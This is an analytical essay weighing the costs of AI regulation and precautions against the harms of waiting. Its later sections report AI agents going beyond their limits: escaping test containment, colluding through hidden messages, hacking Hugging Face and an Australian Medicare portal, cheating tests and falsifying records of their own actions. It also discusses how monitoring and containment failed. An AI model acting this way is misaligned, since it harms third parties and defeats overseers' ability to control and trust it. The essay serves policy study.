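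California's privacy rules provide the best official guide to what audits cost. Economists working for the state estimated that cybersecurity audits would cost $2.0 billion in the first year, compared with $207 million for risk assessments. The two requirements may cover different numbers of businesses, so these totals don't show how the cost of a single audit compares with that of a single assessment. The total for audits should be far lower in Illinois, where the requirement covers only a few large developers.

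A rule's total cost depends more on how many companies it covers than on how much work each one has to do. The California economists expected a risk assessment to take a business 120 hours and cost it $6,768, a small fraction of the highest estimate for a frontier developer. But the state's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and if half of them had to do an assessment, the total cost would be $177 million in the first year.

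Rinehart gives much higher ten-year totals of $4 billion to $7 billion for the risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for the rules on automated decisions. These appear to be ten times too high. The official first-year costs were $207 million and $835 million, respectively, with each later year costing 15% to 30% of those amounts. At Rinehart's 2% discount rate, ten years of these costs total about $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion for the assessments and $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion for automated decisions. Those are still large sums, and they matter for AI policy because Colorado's AI Act contains similar provisions.

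Public spending also rises with the breadth and weight of the duty, as three Californian proposals show:

| Proposal | Whom it would regulate | Estimated yearly cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (July 2025 text) | large developers of AI models | about $2 million for enforcement |
| A new AI commission (proposed ballot measure) | certain frontier AI companies | tens of millions of dollars |
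| AB 1018 | developers and users of automated decision systems | possibly hundreds of millions of dollars |

The second figure comes from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which expected fees and penalties to cover most of it. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* describes the third, an official estimate. State agencies use automated systems to make decisions, so a broad law regulates the government too.

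The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its high-risk duties apply to both the companies that supply AI and the organisations that use it in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The study behind the EU's impact assessment calculated only the cost of compliance. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that this leaves out the costs that companies pass on to customers, any extra burden on small firms and the effects of uncertainty. The calculation also leaves out a possible benefit, since consumers may be more willing to use AI that they trust.

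### What postponement shows

The EU's duties for high-risk AI have not yet applied to anyone. In July 2026, less than a week before most of them were due to start, the EU postponed those to December 2027 and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The year before, Colorado's legislature had also delayed the start of the state's AI Act, from February to June 2026.

These delays show that legislators can postpone a duty before it takes effect, which is easier than repealing one that an agency already enforces. But if an authority cancels a rule before it starts, companies that prepared on time cannot recover the money they spent, while those that ignored the deadline lose nothing. After one or two postponements, more companies are likely to ignore the next deadline, which makes the law less effective.

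The EU delayed its rules mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. That suggests the timetable was badly planned, and perhaps that the cost was underestimated, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. The rules would count as false alarms if legislators had learned, for example, that AI does not discriminate in hiring or does no harm in policing.

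Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that early rules can miss the risks that later cause the most concern. The EU's first proposal, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not contain the words "large language model" or "generative". Early US laws dealt with undisclosed bots, AI analysis of video interviews and bias in hiring software. Language models became the main worry within about two years, and neither the EU proposal nor these US laws would have done much about them.

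A rule aimed at a past hazard does little to prevent new ones, even if it imposes little burden. The early laws were not necessarily mistakes, though, because biased hiring was a real problem then and still is. The EU also added duties for general-purpose models before it adopted the Act in 2024. Its experience supports rules that officials can amend quickly, as Bryan and Teodoridis recommend, more than having no rules.

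### Safeguards before the danger was established

Developers have also taken precautions that no law required. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls ASL-3, which guard against the model being stolen or used to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI also classified two products as a precaution, treating ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability in July 2025 and its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026.

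The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a research version of this system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. Most of those extra refusals would have been mistaken, because very few users ask about weapons.

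On these figures, a technical safeguard costs far more than a reporting law. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running a model would pay another $237 million to check all its traffic this way, hundreds of times the highest estimate of its staff costs under the RAISE Act. But such costs can fall quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesigned system that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the simpler classifier Anthropic compared it with. An estimate of c from a precaution's first year may therefore be much too high for later years.

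A company can switch off a classifier within hours if the danger turns out not to be real, so its only permanent losses are the money it has already spent and the customers it has annoyed. Securing the model against theft is closer to a no-regret measure, because a developer has good commercial reasons to protect its most valuable asset, whatever it thinks about the risk of biological weapons.

OpenAI has been vaguer about its costs. In a 2026 statement, it writes that stricter security in the places where it trains and tests models has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI is best placed to know these costs, but it gives no figure.

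### Training pauses and a cancelled release

The heaviest measures so far have been voluntary pauses. Companies paused work after security incidents in which AI models got out of test environments, so they were responding to confirmed failures, though not to a catastrophe. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

| Measure | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
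|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks | training resumed |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | the run went ahead |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | riskier training environments; outside cybersecurity tests also stopped | several weeks for the training | the company reported the pause on 31 August |
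| OpenAI, September 2026 | reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | both resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | a public release planned for October | cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

None of these pauses was a complete halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold. The two-week and 11-day pauses totaled 25 days, about 7% of a year, but less research time was lost if staff did other useful work.

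The September pause also had a benefit unrelated to any AI catastrophe. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool in common web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. The pause was only partly responsible, because OpenAI could have run this test without stopping its training, though it found the flaw only after making security its priority.

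Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra made customers wait about two to seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that observers had expected it to be much better at working without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a worse product, so holding it back would have had some value even if nobody feared losing control of AI.

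We can infer little from these figures about a long pause imposed by a government. A company that pauses its own work chooses the dates, keeps its staff, and can resume once it has made repairs. A halt of a year or more might send researchers and investment elsewhere, and that loss would not be proportional to the length of the halt.

### Claimed costs

No official estimate includes the harms that critics worry about most, partly because they are hard to observe. The most important is lost innovation. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that inventors already do too little research, because others capture much of the benefit, and that strict rules make this worse by preventing experiments. For example, a limit on the size of models might keep researchers from discovering that larger ones are easier to control.

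The main historical example is nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the world, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency. Alternatives such as molten salt reactors are only now returning.

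The nuclear example is a good warning about rules that favour a particular design, although regulation was not the only reason light water reactors became dominant. The US Navy had already chosen them for its submarines, which gave them a head start. The example is a poor guide to transparency laws, since a developer can comply with SB 53 whatever kind of AI it builds. There is no evidence on the effects of heavier measures. The Legislative Analyst's Office said it was uncertain whether the proposed commission would lead AI companies to change their research or investment in California.

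Another claim is that regulation protects large companies, because they can afford lawyers and small ones cannot. This is plausible for broad statutes, since a risk assessment that costs $6,768 is trivial for a bank but expensive for a shop. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing for a national law, says that privacy and cybersecurity rules will cost small businesses in California nearly $16,000 a year each. That figure comes from a lobby group and is not an estimate for frontier AI laws. Those laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so if anything they favour smaller developers.

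O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without human help. If they are right, the burden on small firms will shrink. That would be a reason to postpone the expensive duties, but hardly the reporting laws, which already cost little.

Critics also say that a developer or country that slows down will lose ground to its rivals. The pauses of 2026 are the only direct evidence, and they show no lasting loss so far. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. But Anthropic had also paused some of its work that summer, so the episode does not show what happens when one company stops and its main rival carries on. Nor does it show what a Chinese developer would gain from a longer American pause.

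### How much benefit would cover the cost

An official who knows roughly what a measure costs, but not what it will prevent, can use break-even analysis. The official calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then judges whether a benefit of that size is believable. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) consider this among other methods for cases where ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. The break-even probability in the four-cell table applies the same idea to p.

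The transparency laws are a convenient case. Suppose that ten developers each spend $283,000 a year on compliance, the highest of the staff estimates, and that the state spends $2 million. The total is about $4.8 million a year. The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk partly as one of more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A law with this cost therefore breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by about half a percentage point. If the law would prevent only a certain share of such incidents, the yearly chance of one has to exceed the following values:

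| Loss from one incident | Law prevents 1% of incidents | Law prevents 5% | Law prevents 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 48% | 10% | 1.9% |
| $10 billion | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.19% |
| $100 billion | 0.48% | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The case for the law is not obvious for the smallest catastrophe that meets the legal definition. Someone who thinks disclosure prevents one incident in a hundred would have to expect such an incident about every other year for the law to be worthwhile. For a loss of $100 billion, the law is worthwhile even to someone who strongly doubts both that such a catastrophe is likely and that disclosure would prevent it. The early classifiers would have to reduce risk by more than the law would. To justify their cost of $237 million a year, they would have to lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by about 0.24 percentage points.

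Charles Jones reasons similarly about extinction. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying that even a 1% probability would justify "economically large and meaningful" action. In his calculation, if a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value that US agencies use, a 1% chance of death costs each person $100,000 on average. For 340 million Americans that comes to $34 trillion, so the $4.8 million law would break even if it removed one seven-millionth of the risk. Nobody can tell whether a law does that, so break-even analysis is not much help at this scale.

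Gibson and Tang favour erring on the side of caution, but they treat regulation as a real option, an investment the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. They emphasise the flexibility a government can build into a law, while Rinehart uses the same theory to emphasise the flexibility it gives up by passing one. The record so far supports Gibson and Tang's view better for reporting laws, which legislators have already revised cheaply, than for broad statutes, where thousands of companies may have spent money before the rules change.

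## What AI incidents and trials say about waiting

An official using break-even analysis still has to guess what share of incidents a law would prevent. In 2026 AI companies disclosed cases in which their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. Two of these cases are documented well enough to show when the warning signs appeared, when somebody noticed them and when somebody acted, which gives a rough idea of the consequences of waiting. Most claims about what an earlier measure would have achieved are still judgements, because nobody can rerun the events.

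### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

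| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages, which OpenAI had not intended |
| 26 May | Some agents get around a block on internet access; an internal team notices at about this time |
| 26 June | Agents take control of an internal software service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the cybersecurity test, and they decide not to stop it |
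| 5 July | After the service crashes, staff discover the takeover and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

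The attack began 46 days after agents first got around the block and 14 days after the June alert. On 27 June the staff on call correctly traced the activity to the test and worked out that the agents were passing messages and using the service to reach other systems. Hindsight bias can make such warnings look clearer than they were, but the staff had much of the information they needed to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

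OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

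OpenAI's first late fallback was to close the security hole it had found, which it did on 5 and 6 July. This failed because it did not make the agents any less ready to look for other holes, and they found one within about a day of the test resuming.

OpenAI's later response did not limit the attack either, because the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. OpenAI's next alert came a week later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its own role only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

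The delay also led to a second break-in. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of OpenAI's own systems. After that, the fallback worked reasonably well. OpenAI stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems and had shut down the research model by 25 July. Nobody can take back the copied data, but the damage seems to have been repairable.

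Stricter containment would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI now bars its riskiest tests from any direct or indirect route to the internet and puts two independent barriers around them. Better monitoring might have been enough. OpenAI says its current system, which checks the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this, since METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's fixes.

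An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June nobody did. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts may be a more important change. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This very low threshold for precaution makes sense because needlessly pausing one test does little harm.

OpenAI might also have reduced the danger with less effort by removing the 198 of the test's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. The test's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Removing them would probably have left far fewer agents looking for a way to cheat, though OpenAI would have had to identify those tasks first.

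The test that led to the attack was an early oversight measure, because OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The earlier comparison of four AI measures included a cost for testing but no chance that testing would cause harm. A law that requires developers to test for dangerous abilities should therefore also set standards for containing those tests.

### The Medicare portal

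The breach in Australia did less damage than the attack on Hugging Face but took much longer to come to light. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine was blocked from some of the data on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and found a way into the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of the following dates from documents that a minister released to parliament in November.

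| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
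| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The main downside of waiting was that the flaw stayed open for 88 days, during which anyone else could have found and used it.

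If the clock for a reporting deadline had started on 12 August and the agency had still needed five days to respond, the portal would have gone offline on day 62 under New York's 72-hour limit and on day 74 under California's 15-day limit. Even the stricter limit would have shortened the delay by less than a third, because more than half of it passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or the agency, could have shortened that part.

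Neither state's law would have helped. New York's was not yet in force. California's was, but under it reports go to a state office, and it focuses on incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it probably did not cover this one. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify. OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between recording the breach and reporting it ["validating and investigating the facts"], according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

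OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a review it had begun because of the attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. This matters for any policy of waiting for evidence. Before August, no AI agent was known to have hacked a government website, but only because nobody had looked.

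Searching through old records is also expensive. In October OpenAI said that its review was costing more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Suppose that stopping the cybersecurity test on 27 June and investigating it thoroughly would have cost $1 million, and that if the problem was serious, this had an even chance of saving one month of the later review. The break-even probability of a serious problem would then be

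1/(0.5 × 15) ≈ 0.13.

The $1 million and the even chance are invented, and OpenAI might have needed much of the review anyway. But the calculation leaves out Hugging Face's losses, and including them would lower the threshold.

The Australian government could have prevented the breach without any AI law. The portal was an old system, and Kwon described the break-in as "not super-sophisticated". After the breach, the responsible minister asked officials to move the data to a better-protected site. Moving it earlier would have been close to a no-regret measure, because human hackers could have exploited the same flaw.

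The government's handling of the email shows another limit of reporting rules. The email arrived in an inbox for tips from the public and went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Staff then rated the incident as low impact, and the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year, learned of it nine days after the email arrived. A duty to report would work better if it specified whom a company must tell and who must pass the information on.

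In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. The review recommends only that officials consider compulsory reporting and creates no duty or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although headlines announced that Australia would make reporting compulsory. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would also create a regulator able to evaluate AI models independently. The government has not published the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how well the recommendations fit what went wrong.

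### Other companies' incidents

Similar failures occurred elsewhere. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls the Gemini case the first known escape of its kind, which seems to conflict with the earlier date for Anthropic's models.

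Failures at three companies within a few months suggest that the problem goes beyond one careless laboratory, which strengthens the case for a common containment standard. But incident counts are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents.

### Which measures would have helped

The next table compares four early measures in the two best-documented cases. The last two columns are judgements.

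| Measure | Was it in force? | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment standard | only as OpenAI's own practice | would probably have prevented the attack | of little use, because the agent was meant to use the internet |
| Monitoring of agents | in part | could have prevented the attack if staff had acted on it | could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach |
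| Duty to report harm to the victim | no, at the companies' discretion | little difference, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection | up to 26 days sooner |
| Outside testing | outside investigators came after the attack | might have exposed the weak isolation | might have found the flaw in the portal |

Reporting rules have the broadest political support, but a rule that applies only after a serious harm would have made little difference to the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. If OpenAI had been required to tell a regulator in late May that agents were getting around its internet block, someone outside the company could have asked why the training continued, and other developers could have checked their own test environments. The Australian review's recommendation would allow for such a duty because it covers "misaligned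 behaviour", meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend, as well as cyber incidents.

Near-miss reports depend on companies being willing to look for their own failures. METR wrote that, while drafting its findings, it was aware that harsh treatment might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. OpenAI set the period METR could study and could remove non-public information. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Australia may give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That seems sensible for near misses, but it would weaken the incentive to prevent harm if it also covered serious negligence.

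### What a contained incident confirms

Some AI failures that were speculative a few years ago have now happened. AI agents have escaped from test environments, cooperated without permission and broken into other companies' systems. The attack on Hugging Face was a small case of loss of control, since nobody had directed the agents to do it. An authority deciding whether to require better containment now knows that such escapes can happen, and has to estimate only how often they will and how much a standard would help.

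A catastrophe would require agents to cause harm on a far larger scale than they did in July, and people to be unable to stop them. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI's staff could still shut the test down. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated systems that graded them.

METR reports that agents studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different runs or different records. The difference matters because monitoring, which might have helped in both cases, depends on accurate records.

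How far these incidents should change the estimated probability of catastrophe depends on how likely they would have been if AI were not on a path to catastrophe. Suppose an official began with a probability of 5%. If such incidents had a 90% chance of occurring on a path to catastrophe and a 60% chance otherwise, the new probability is

(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.

If the second of these chances were only 30%, the new probability would be about 14%. Someone who regards the incidents as ordinary security failures will favour the first figure, and someone who thinks a well-behaved AI system would never have joined such an attack will favour 14%. Neither figure reaches the 37.5% threshold for the long pause in the earlier comparison, but 14% is above the 10% threshold for testing.

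One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. If so, an authority waiting for clearer evidence may never get it. This is the investigator's personal judgement, and another warning came from Australia a few weeks later, though it concerned an earlier event. But the worry is reasonable, because agents that were better at falsifying records would leave less evidence of their failures.

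Better investigations could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers examine whether particular training runs caused an incident, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would work. A full investigation might take weeks or months. The answers would help show whether the incident came from a badly secured test or from a deeper problem with how companies train agents, which is what the two officials in the example disagree about.

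### A biology trial with novices

For biological weapons, the best experimental evidence gives some support to waiting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the central steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance would produce.

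The result is evidence against the fear that the models of mid-2025 could turn an untrained person into a capable virologist. A large effect would have suggested that Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 protections of May 2025 came just in time. Instead, they may have been partly a response to a false alarm, at least about novices.

But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the central steps. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues combined the results for individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

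The trial also did not test people with laboratory training, whom AI might help in other ways, and developers have since released much stronger models. An authority could reasonably have used the result to postpone costly restrictions in early 2026, but would need to repeat the trial with newer models to keep relying on it. Trials like this one can make waiting safer because they produce evidence without waiting for an attack.

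### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who proposed the adaptive speed limit, say the call looks premature in hindsight.

On the record so far, they seem right about the pause itself. The models that followed GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe, and a six-month pause would have delayed whatever good they did. It probably would not have prevented the incidents of 2026 either, because researchers could not have studied agents that did not yet exist. In Gan's model, too, safety research on early models is worth less if much of it becomes obsolete.

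Like the quiet year after California's veto of SB 1047, the quiet years after the letter are only weak evidence that it overestimated the danger. The letter was also mainly about where AI was heading, so the absence of a catastrophe by 2026 does not yet show that the risk wasn't real.

The letter also asked laboratories to use the six months to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, a request that looks better in hindsight than the pause. A protocol written in 2023 would have needed repeated revision to cover agents that work together for days, but with a shared standard and outside auditors, laboratories might have noticed by the spring of 2026 that their test environments were too weak. They could have started on the standard without stopping any training.
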